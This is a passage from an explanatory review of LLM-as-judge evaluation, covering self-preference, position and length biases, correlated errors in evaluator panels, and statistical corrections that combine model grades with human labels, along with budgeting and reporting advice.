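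Not all evaluators favor models from their own family. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested evaluators on HealthBench, a medical benchmark graded with rubrics. Google's Gemma models tended to overrate one another, and the smallest overrated itself by nearly 11 points. Meta's Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves or one another. Bias was lower on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

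### When self-preference is deserved

A strong model should often prefer its own answers because they are often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual and coding questions with checkable answers to separate this deserved preference from bias. Eleven evaluators compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The key measurements used only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

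When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer on the mathematics questions, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because its own answer was seldom the wrong one. Suppose its answer is the correct one in 96 of 100 pairs, and it picks its own answer in all 96. At the 86% rate, it also picks its own answer in about 3.4 of the other four pairs, so about 97% of its choices of its own answer are correct.

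The share of undeserved choices is small here, but it could be much larger in a close contest. Against an equally good rival, the evaluator's answer would be the correct one in only 50 of 100 pairs. If the evaluator behaved the same way, it would pick its own answer in all 50 of those pairs and in 43 of the other 50, so a true tie would look like a 93–7 win.

An evaluator may also vote for its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the evaluator's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the evaluator just can't tell that the answers are wrong, it should vote for the other model's answer as often as its own. Only the excess votes for its own answer count as self-preference.

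This control removed, on average, 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant, but some evaluators still showed a clear bias. On the factual benchmark MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own inferior answers 65.4% of the time, 23.3 percentage points more often than it voted for other models' inferior answers.

Although 90% of the measured effect disappears, the remaining 10% is the part that can change the order of models. If an evaluator accepts every model's wrong answers equally often, the gaps between models shrink but their order stays the same. In the example at the start of this section, a difference of 10 points between models was enough to reverse the order, and Llama's excess was more than twice that. The 90% figure also comes from older evaluators, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, so it may not apply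 to current ones.

### The trouble with using other models as the gold standard

Open-ended questions have no correct answer to check against, so researchers often use other models' verdicts to measure quality. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined the verdicts of three models and subtracted the resulting win rate from the one an evaluator gave itself. For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B, while the three models gave it 54.5%, so by this measure Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 percentage points.

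The three models were not a very reliable standard, however. In a check on 100 questions, they gave Llama 3.1 70B a win rate of 66% against a smaller version, and people gave it 63%. But the models and people picked the same winner on only 74 questions. The 3-point difference is also as large as some of the biases the paper reports, such as 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B. The method can therefore detect large biases, like the 41.7 points it found for Qwen's smallest model, but it can't reliably detect small ones.

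*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of roughly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave answers from 20 models scores out of ten, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. They measured how often an evaluator chose its own answer from such a pair in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer when both equal answers came from other models.

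Self-preference ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which chose its own answers much less often than the baseline. Eight models significantly favored themselves and nine significantly favored others. But the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal, so some "equal" pairs probably contained a better answer, and a model that chose its own answer in those pairs may have been right. Human experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal labels on 79.8% of a deliberately difficult sample.

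Using models as the gold standard can also hide a bias they share with the evaluator. If they all overrate long answers, subtracting the gold-standard verdict from the evaluator's cancels out the shared bias. A measured bias of zero then shows only that the evaluator is no more biased than those models.

### What causes self-preference

An early explanation of why LLM evaluators favor their own writing was that they recognize it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that the better a model was at identifying its own text, the more it preferred that text. Other researchers have suggested that evaluators favor text they find predictable, which their own text tends to be. If so, a model could prefer its own writing without recognizing it.

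Writing style appears to contribute to evaluators' preference for their own answers. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, the self-preference of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference without using text the models had written. Ten models each chose 20 sentences for a story from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences, then scored their own and one another's selections. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other evaluator also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After the researchers controlled for such differences in quality and excluded two evaluators that gave almost everything the same score, self-preference averaged 0.003 points.

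The evaluators didn't favor stories that matched their own choices, even though each model chose a mix of sentences recognizable enough to make this possible. This suggests that preference for familiar writing explains much of the bias in ordinary evaluations, though choosing story elements is quite different from answering questions.

### Rankings on MT-Bench after correcting for bias

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, reanalyzed GPT-4's grades on MT-Bench. They modeled the probability that GPT-4 prefers response A to response B as

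P(A beats B) = σ(ability of A − ability of B + position effect + family effect + length effect)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into 50%. The estimates are easier to interpret as win rates between two equally good responses:

| Advantage of one response | Estimate | Its expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Comes from the evaluator's family | +0.411 | 60% |
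| Is longer by one standard deviation | +0.163 | 54% |
| Appears first | −0.165 | 46% |

Removing the bias terms from this model changed the order of about one in ten pairs of ranked models, a Kendall correlation of 0.80 between the two rankings.

The length result is the most secure, with a 95% interval of 0.058 to 0.268. The printed interval for position, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero, although the paper treats the effect as established. The upper limit is probably missing a minus sign, because the estimate would lie in the middle of the interval if the limit were −0.076.

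The family result is much weaker. The paper gives no interval for it, and the grades came from GPT-4. If one evaluator consistently rates OpenAI's models highly, its grades alone can't show whether it is biased or those models are better, so the statistical model has to separate the two by assumption. The paper also reports that provider-affiliated models rose the most after correction, although removing an unfair advantage should have lowered them. The reanalysis shows that the ranking depends on how researchers model bias, but it doesn't establish that the corrected order is more accurate.

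### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to favor a response because of where it appears. It cancels out of a ranking if every model appears first and second equally often against the same opponents. In the MT-Bench data, Anthropic's claude-v1 appeared mostly second and llama-13b mostly first, so GPT-4's estimated preference for the second response would have helped Claude and hurt Llama.

Norman and colleagues showed each MT-Bench pair to 21 evaluators in both orders. They measured position bias as the distance between 50% and how often the evaluator chose the first position. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose one position about 69% of the time. Newer models weren't always less biased. GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 had 0.094, though Claude Opus 4.6 had only 0.004.

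An evaluator could score zero on this measure by favoring the first response on half the questions and the second on the rest. The flip rate, the share of verdicts that change when the responses swap places, detects this bias. The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B had a flip rate of 7.7% on MT-Bench and 25.3% on JudgeBench, which fits its poor accuracy on JudgeBench. Evaluators seem to rely more on position when they can't tell which answer is right. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate evaluators on JudgeBench, changed their verdicts less often there than on MT-Bench.

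### Length and style bias

Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content deserves. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in answer length and the evaluator's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 evaluators. They conclude that length bias has become much less of a practical concern, at least with the one set of grading instructions they tested and with built-in reasoning suppressed.

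In the medical study, by contrast, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher, after accounting for the question, the evaluator, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position. In the simulated consultations, the gain was 1.66 to 3.00 places. Each ranking has only eight answers, so a gain of this size could easily reorder the middle of the table.

Neither study separates length from quality. Longer medical answers may be more complete and deserve their higher ranks. On MT-Bench, a correlation near zero could hide a bias if the longer answers were slightly worse. An experiment that Ansari and colleagues cite gives stronger evidence of length bias, because long responses still scored highly when paired with unrelated questions. Length bias is therefore worth testing for, especially when one model writes much longer answers than another.

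### Swapping the order and hiding names

Showing every pair in both orders is the most reliable way to correct position bias. Each model then appears in each position equally often, so the average advantage cancels out. This requires twice as many judgments, and if verdicts that change with the order count as ties, some pairs remain undecided. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge on JudgeBench, this happens for about a quarter of pairs.

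Swapping does nothing about self-preference or length bias. In the medical study, correcting for position left the self-preference of 1.22 places unchanged.

The medical evaluators favored their own answers even without seeing the models' names. On a subset of 200 questions, adding the names reduced this self-preference slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Perhaps some evaluators didn't connect the names with themselves.

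More direct labels can have a larger effect. In a second experiment by Chae, Kim and colleagues, evaluators scored a selection about 0.4 points higher on the seven-point scale when told it was "your own selection" than when told it came from another language model. The effect was about the same whether the label was true or false. Benchmark designers should therefore leave out names and labels, which has no downside, but an anonymous evaluation can still be biased.

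### Changing how the evaluator decides

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that evaluators favored their own wrong answers less often when they first reasoned step by step. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their own control, the results were inconsistent, and self-preference increased in several Qwen models. Reasoning may improve accuracy without reducing an evaluator's bias toward its own answers.

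Yang and colleagues had evaluators choose the better response separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the response chosen on most of the five won. This reduced bias by 31.5% on average. At that rate, LongCat's bias of 0.307 would fall to about 0.21, which is still large. Rewriting answers in a common style also reduces self-preference, but the rewriting model may introduce or correct errors, in which case the benchmark also measures the rewriting model's work.

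### Mixed panels

A panel of several models dilutes any one member's bias. In the medical study, including Sol's own rankings in the panel improved its average rank by about 0.37 places, compared with the 2.94-place difference when Sol was the only evaluator. The remaining bias can still decide close contests, as it did between Sol and Sonnet.

A panel is much less useful when its members make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority label from 100 people served as the correct answer. With k evaluators whose errors have an average correlation of c, the number of independent votes is roughly

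effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item.

The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, and the best single model's was 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But researchers often don't know in advance which evaluator is best, and the panel beat its members' average accuracy of about 67.5%. Some of the apparent errors may also be defensible readings, since people often disagreed with each other.

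*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower average correlation of 0.206 among ten open models, so their ten votes carried about as much information as 3.5 independent votes. Differences in model family, prompt style or training didn't eliminate the shared errors. Treating the votes as independent understated the variance of the average vote by a factor of about 2.85. This would make confidence intervals about 40% too narrow, so a lead could look significant when it isn't.

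A second evaluator can still show that a ranking depends on which evaluator is used. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) examined 15 expected head-to-head results between models. Twelve held up with the main evaluator, but only eight held up with every evaluator that tested them. When evaluators disagree about which model is ahead, a benchmark should report the disagreement instead of hiding it in an average. Agreement is weaker evidence that the ranking is right, because the evaluators may share the bias that produced it.

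### Excluding related evaluators

Excluding a model from grading its own answers removes direct self-preference, and excluding other models in its family removes most family preference. The same evaluators should still grade every model in a comparison. If a strict evaluator like Terra grades every other model but not itself, Terra's average score rises because it leaves out Terra's strict grades. To compare GPT-5.6 Sol with Claude Sonnet 5, for example, researchers could use only evaluators from Google and Qwen.

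An evaluator from a different family than the model it grades can still share that model's errors. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them. Some models are also trained on other companies' outputs, so models with different family names may still be related.

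### Statistical adjustment

A statistical model can adjust for length and position without new grades, but it needs a way to distinguish bias from quality. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the consensus of ten evaluators for this, training a small neural network to adjust each evaluator's ratings toward it. On 100 new prompts, the average correlation between the evaluators' ratings and human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

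This substantial gain suggests that many of the evaluators' biases pointed in different directions. But according to the paper, the method can reinforce a bias that most evaluators share. If eight of ten evaluators overrate long answers, the adjustment will push the other two toward the same mistake. It can also make an unusually accurate evaluator worse.

Giving more weight to better evaluators doesn't solve this either. Kohli tested established weighting methods, including some that used the correct labels to set the weights. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent evaluators would have achieved. Weighting can't help when all nine models give the same wrong answer, because any set of weights produces that answer.

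Researchers can also estimate t and f and correct the scores for them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both rates in its estimate of accuracy and allows them to vary between groups of outputs. This matters for rankings because, in the example at the start of this section, applying one average correction to both models would change their scores but leave the worse model ahead. Restoring the right order requires separate rates for each model, which researchers can estimate by having people grade a sample of each model's answers.

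## Dividing the budget between human and model grading

An LLM evaluator can grade 1,000 answers for the price of a few human labels, but estimating its error rates requires some human labels. Most evaluation budgets can cover some of each. The number of human labels needed depends mainly on the accuracy of the evaluator and of the model under test.

### What the grades cost

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts human evaluation at $5 per judgment, or $50,000 for 10,000 judgments. Specialists cost more, and *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists who label data.

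Model grades cost a few cents or less. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, reports that judging the results of 60,000 search queries cost $946 with Claude 3 Sonnet (1.6 cents per query) and $79 with the smaller Claude 3 Haiku (0.13 cents per query). Both models are old, and such figures go out of date quickly. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) calls its own cost comparison a snapshot, because prompt length, hidden reasoning and vendors' price changes all affect it.

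Expert grading can also take a long time. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations compared work products, such as spreadsheets and slide decks, without knowing who or what had made them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Testing one model took nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or roughly 2,000 hours of expert time.

OpenAI, which built GDPval, also trained a model to make these comparisons. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which experts agreed with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert grading and don't consider the automated grader a full substitute.

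HealthBench, the medical benchmark with rubrics, includes 60,896 physician grades for checking an evaluator. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with the physicians on a sample of 3,000 graded responses. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 out of 1 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. Two physicians scored 0.76 on the same measure when their grades were compared with each other in *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026). The two figures come from different data, so they show only that GPT-4.1 is in the same range as a second physician.

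After that check, *Does the Citation Matter?* used GPT-4.1 to apply 41,180 criteria to 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries. At two cents per criterion, this would cost about $820. Physicians at $5 per summary would cost about $17,400, even if one physician judged all of a summary's criteria in a single reading.

Human grading is also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, points out that a second group of experts would produce different numbers. Adding newer models to the benchmark gets harder as the original experts become unavailable.

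### Why more model grades don't remove bias

Suppose a model answers 60% of a benchmark's questions correctly. The evaluator accepts 95% of its correct answers and rejects 85% of its wrong ones, so it accepts the other 15%. With a for true accuracy, and t and f for the acceptance rates of correct and wrong answers, the expected score is

s = a × t + (1 − a) × f = 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.63

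The raw score is therefore 3 points too high on average. More answers reduce the random error, which the standard error measures, but not this bias. With 2,200 answers, the standard error is 1.0 point, so a typical 95% confidence interval runs from 61% to 65%. If researchers repeated the evaluation many times, only about 17% of the intervals would contain the true 60%. With 22,000 answers, the standard error falls to 0.3 points, and almost none of the intervals would contain it.

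In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) scored five language-model setups on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and repeated the analysis 50 times. Confidence intervals from the raw scores never contained the true value, while corrected intervals did about 95% of the time. The "true" values were GPT-5's grades, so the experiment tests the statistical method, not whether any model agrees with people.

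A biased score can still be more accurate than an unbiased one. In the example, 200 human labels alone would give a standard error of 3.5 points. The raw score's typical error, including bias, is √(3² + 1.0²), or 3.2 points. A team that knew the bias was this small could skip the human labels, but measuring the bias requires human labels.

### Two ways to correct the score

Both corrections use a calibration set. Suppose people grade 200 of the model's answers, chosen at random, and the evaluator grades those 200 and another 2,000. People accept 120 of the 200. The evaluator accepts 114 of those 120 and 12 of the 80 that people rejected.

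The error-rate adjustment, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from medical screening. It estimates t and f from the calibration set and solves the equation for s to find the true accuracy:

a = (s − f) / (t − f) = (0.63 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15) = 0.60

Its weakness is that dividing by t − f magnifies sampling errors. If the evaluator accepted 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, t − f would be 0.2, and every sampling error would become five times as large.

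Prediction-powered inference doesn't estimate t and f at all. It takes the evaluator's score on the 2,000 other answers and subtracts the evaluator's average error on the 200 that people graded. The evaluator accepted 126 of the 200 and people accepted 120, so the average error is 6 / 200, or 3 points:

corrected score = 63% − 3% = 60%

This is more precise than using the 200 labels alone because much of the sampling error cancels out. Suppose the random sample contained only 116 correct answers, and the evaluator accepted 110 of them along with 13 of the 84 wrong ones. The model's score from the human labels alone would be 58%. But the evaluator's score on the same answers would also be low, at 61.5%, so its measured error would be 3.5 points and the corrected score would be 59.5%.

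Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of this estimate. With m answers in the calibration set and n others,

variance = s(1 − s) / n + [a(1 − t) + (1 − a)f − (s − a)²] / m

The first term is the ordinary sampling error of the evaluator's score. The second is the uncertainty about its average error. Inside the brackets, a(1 − t) + (1 − a)f is the share of answers that the evaluator misgrades, here 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.09, and s − a is the bias of 0.03. The variance is therefore

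0.2331 / 2,000 + (0.09 − 0.0009) / 200 = 0.000117 + 0.000446 = 0.000562

The standard error is the square root, 2.4 points. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels, so grading more answers with the model would help only a little.

For the error-rate adjustment, the formula is

variance = [s(1 − s) / n + (a × t(1 − t) + (1 − a) × f(1 − f)) / m] / (t − f)²

which gives a standard error of 2.8 points. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the adjustment is always less precise than prediction-powered inference unless the evaluator is perfect.

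A tuned version does better than either. It starts from the human labels and gives the evaluator a weight, λ:

corrected score = human score on the calibration set + λ × (evaluator's score on the other answers − evaluator's score on the calibration set)

Setting λ to 1 gives the subtraction above, and setting it to 0 ignores the evaluator. The best weight is

λ = n / (n + m) × a(1 − a)(t − f) / [s(1 − s)]

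or about 0.75 here, and it lowers the standard error to 2.2 points. In practice researchers estimate λ from the calibration set. When all grades are yes or no, no standard method that uses only these grades can do better in large samples.

The difference between methods is much larger with a poor evaluator. Chen and colleagues tested them on people's votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 41 to 49 votes per comparison for calibration. In the comparison with Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.2 chose Claude in 64% of the cases where people had and in half of the cases where they hadn't. Across the comparisons, the 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the adjustment, 35 to 44 with plain subtraction, and 27 to 30 with the tuned version. The tuned intervals were valid but not much use, since the 41 to 49 votes alone would give intervals about that narrow.

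### The budget for the worked case

The table below compares the options, assuming $5 per human label and $0.02 per model grade. The last column shows how many human labels would give the same standard error without model grades.

| Method | Cost | Bias | Standard error | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,200 model grades, uncorrected | $44 | +3 points | 1.0 point | Not comparable |
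| 200 human labels alone | $1,000 | None | 3.5 points | 200 |
| Both, error-rate adjustment | $1,044 | Almost none | 2.8 points | 299 |
| Both, prediction-powered inference | $1,044 | None | 2.4 points | 427 |
| Both, tuned version | $1,044 | Almost none | 2.2 points | 499 |
| 427 human labels alone | $2,135 | None | 2.4 points | 427 |

Prediction-powered inference costs about half as much as human labels alone for the same precision. The $44 of model grades replaces 227 human labels, so it saves money whenever a human label costs more than about 19 cents. If each label took an hour, as in GDPval, this would save 227 hours of expert time.

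These figures leave out the cost of choosing the evaluator. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) counts every human label used to select evaluators, fit the correction and validate the result. If the team had used another 200 labels to compare prompts, its total would be $2,044, and almost all the savings on the first model would disappear. Significant savings would come only from later models, which could reuse the prompt.

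Landesberg and Narayan give a square-root rule for splitting a budget between the two kinds of grade. Applied to the variance formula above, it is

n / m = √[(A / B) × (cost of a human-labeled answer / cost of a model grade)]

where A is s(1 − s) and B is the expression in brackets. Here A / B is about 2.6. A human-labeled answer costs $5.02, because the evaluator grades it too, so the cost ratio is 251. The best ratio is then about 26 other answers for every human-labeled one, and the same budget would buy 189 human labels and 4,800 other grades. The standard error would fall only from 2.4 points to 2.3, so a team doesn't need to get the split exactly right.

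Divekar's results show how easy it is to overspend on model grades. Divekar estimated how many of the top four search results were relevant. With 30 human labels alone, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Sonnet's 60,000 grades reduced it to 3.50, about the same as using (4.45 / 3.50)² × 30 ≈ 48 human labels alone. Sonnet therefore replaced about 18 human labels for $946, or over $50 each. But Divekar also found that grading 3,000 queries gave almost the same precision as grading 60,000, which would reduce Sonnet's cost to about $47, or under $3 per label replaced.

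In a live search system, the same method ranked three versions using 8,400 model judgments and 100 human labels, which took experts two hours. The uncorrected model grades had failed to separate the versions. A test on real customers confirmed the method's ranking, and the winning version raised daily sales by about 4%. This is only one case, but few studies check an evaluator's ranking against what users later do.

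### The limit on what model grades can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that model grades often can't even double the value of the human labels. Their paper's subtitle is "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data". The most that an unbiased correction can achieve depends on the correlation ρ between the evaluator's grades and the true ones:

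largest possible multiplier = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

This is the limit with unlimited free model grades. By the theorem, if the evaluator agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the tested model answers correctly, then ρ² can't exceed one half, so the multiplier can't exceed two.

The worked case doesn't meet this condition. The evaluator's grades are right 91% of the time (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.85), and the model's answers are right only 60% of the time. Keeping the evaluator the same and changing the model shows what happens as models improve:

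| Model's true accuracy | Evaluator's agreement with the truth | 200 labels are worth, plain subtraction | Tuned version | Tuned, unlimited model grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 91.0% | 427 | 499 | 586 |
| 80% | 93.0% | 370 | 456 | 523 |
| 90% | 94.0% | 256 | 372 | 408 |
| 95% | 94.5% | 154 | 302 | 318 |

Only the last row meets the condition, and its limit is about 1.6 times the human labels. Plain subtraction in that row is worse than ignoring the evaluator. Out of 2,000 answers from the 95% model, the evaluator rejects 85 of the 100 wrong ones but also 95 of the 1,900 correct ones. More than half of its rejections are mistakes, so a rejection is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. For the 60% model, only 60 of the evaluator's 740 rejections are mistakes.

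High agreement therefore doesn't guarantee savings. An evaluator that accepted a random 95% of the last model's answers would agree with the truth 90.5% of the time and have no bias, but its grades wouldn't help identify the wrong answers. High agreement also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking without calibration. Dorner and colleagues show that an evaluator with 91% agreement could be off by 9 points in either direction, so it would be certain to rank two models correctly only if they were more than 18 points apart.

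In their experiments on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU and on MT-Bench, the multiplier stayed below two even in most cases where the evaluator was the stronger model. The exception was when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. Using the probability an evaluator gave to an answer, instead of a yes or no, raised the multiplier somewhat, to slightly above two for Llama-3 70B but not for the strongest models.

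Savings can be larger when grading is much easier than answering, as in answer matching with a correct key. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that accept some bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* restricts t and f to ranges that the calibration set makes plausible, so a few unlucky labels can't produce an extreme correction. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that don't group the answers. Also grouping answers by the evaluator's confidence made the error up to 30% lower than with the best alternative, and the gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

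The bound matters most when a team judges new frontier models without reference answers, because the evaluator is then unlikely to be much better than the model it grades. In that case, the team should expect to need at least half as many human labels as it would without an evaluator.

### Calibration sets that don't represent the models

The corrections assume that the 200 labeled answers are a random sample of the answers being scored. If the evaluator's error rates differ by model, each model needs its own calibration set. Ranking ten models with 200 labels each would take 2,000 labels and cost $10,000, and the difference between any two models would still be uncertain by about 6.6 points in either direction if their errors were independent.

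It is tempting to estimate t and f once and use them for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the results with Mistral Large as the evaluator, given as Gemma's lead in percentage points:

| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
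| Raw scores | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Error-rate adjustment, shared calibration | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate calibration | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, using one calibration for both models made an already wrong estimate of the gap between them much worse, with a 95% interval from −49.3 to −19.4. Mistral Large could barely tell Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones. The difference between the rates at which it accepted correct and wrong answers (t − f) was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, so a correction based on one model was badly wrong for the other. Calibrating each model separately put the right model ahead but overstated its lead.

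Fiedler recommends estimating t − f for each model and checking whether the values differ. A clear difference is a good reason not to share calibration, but failing to find one doesn't guarantee that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, yet shared calibration showed Qwen ahead with apparent confidence when the models were nearly tied.

Landesberg and Narayan suggest a cheaper compromise. They fit the correction on one model setup, then label a small sample from each of the others to test whether the correction's average error is still zero. The correction carried over to three setups but failed for a fourth, which they had deliberately made unhelpful, and the test detected this. When the correction fails, they advise refitting it or not publishing an absolute score.

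In the worked case, a sample of 50 labels gives the evaluator's average error only to within about 8 points. That is precise enough to detect a severe failure, but not a smaller bias that could still reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores.

### Choosing which answers people grade

Random selection is the safest default, and the usual alternative of checking the evaluator's rejections gives a badly distorted picture. Suppose people grade 100 answers that the evaluator accepted and 100 that it rejected. In the worked case, about 90 of the accepted answers and 8 of the rejected ones are correct, which suggests an accuracy of 49%. Weighting each group by its share of all the answers fixes this:

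0.63 × 0.905 + 0.37 × 0.081 = 0.60

The same principle applies when the choice of what people grade changes as results come in. Leaderboards often ask people to compare models that are close together, because those votes are the most informative about the ranking. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides each vote's contribution by the probability of choosing that pair of models, so a vote on a pair with a 10% chance of being chosen counts twice as much as a vote on a pair with a 20% chance. Without these weights, the way pairs are chosen can change the ranking, however many votes people cast.

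The method reduced costs by up to 53% in simulations, but Sargent and colleagues prove that some random selection has to continue unless the evaluator is perfect. More precision is needed, since in October 2026 the data from Arena's mathematics leaderboard were consistent with its top model ranking anywhere from 1st to 29th.

Metric Match instead selects answers for people to grade so that it can estimate how closely an evaluator's scores track theirs. It has several other models score all the answers and draws 20 random sets. It measures how closely the evaluator agrees with those models on each set and on the full data, then sends people the set where the two figures are closest. Averaged over 15 datasets, this reduced the estimation error by 18.7% and the number of human labels needed by 32.5%. On one medical dataset, it saved $1,041.67.

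This works only if a set that is typical of how models agree with each other is also typical of how the evaluator agrees with people. The estimate can be biased, so a sample chosen this way shouldn't replace the random calibration set for correcting a score. Unell and colleagues accept the possible bias because the unbiased estimate from a very small random sample can be too imprecise to be much use.

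### When the human labels are wrong

Every correction here treats the human label as the truth. Suppose 60% of answers are correct and the raters misgrade a random 10% of all answers. They will correctly accept 54% of all answers (0.60 × 0.90) and wrongly accept another 4% (0.40 × 0.10), so the corrected score will settle at 58%. More labels of the same kind will make that estimate more precise but won't remove the error. The correction would even lower a perfect evaluator's raw score from 60% to 58%.

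Errors on this scale are plausible in expert work. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 graded cases, most of which had only two graders. Some of these cases may have no single correct rating, and the corrected score then estimates how often similar raters would say yes. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two groups of physicians made the same 82,500 decisions to measure agreement between the groups. Few teams can afford that, but having a second rater grade 50 of the 200 calibration answers would add only $250 to the worked budget and would reveal a serious problem.

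Spending the same $250 on 50 new answers would reduce the standard error from 2.4 points to 2.2. The second ratings are a better use of the money if nobody has yet measured how well the raters agree.

### What a report should state

For the worked case, a minimal statement would be: "Corrected accuracy 60.0% (95% confidence interval 55.4% to 64.6%), by prediction-powered inference from 200 randomly selected human-labeled answers and 2,000 others. Raw evaluator score 63.0%." Readers also need the following details, several of which come from Fiedler's checklist:

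- The evaluator's exact version, prompt and settings, and whether it saw a reference answer.
- Who graded the calibration answers, what instructions they followed, how many people graded each answer and how often they agreed.
- How the researchers selected the calibration answers, how many came from each model, and their reasons if several models shared one set.
- The share of correct answers and the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepted, for each model, with confidence intervals.
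- For a comparison, a confidence interval for the difference between the models, calculated from the same questions for both.
- Which sources of chance the intervals include: the choice of questions, the calibration sample, repeated runs of the evaluator, or all of them.
- The number of human labels, including those for choosing the evaluator and its prompt, with the hours they took, the prices of both kinds of grade and the date of those prices.
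- Any sign that the correction is unreliable, such as a small t − f or a large difference in it between models. The authors should then make a weaker claim, and not switch to whichever correction gives the most favorable result.
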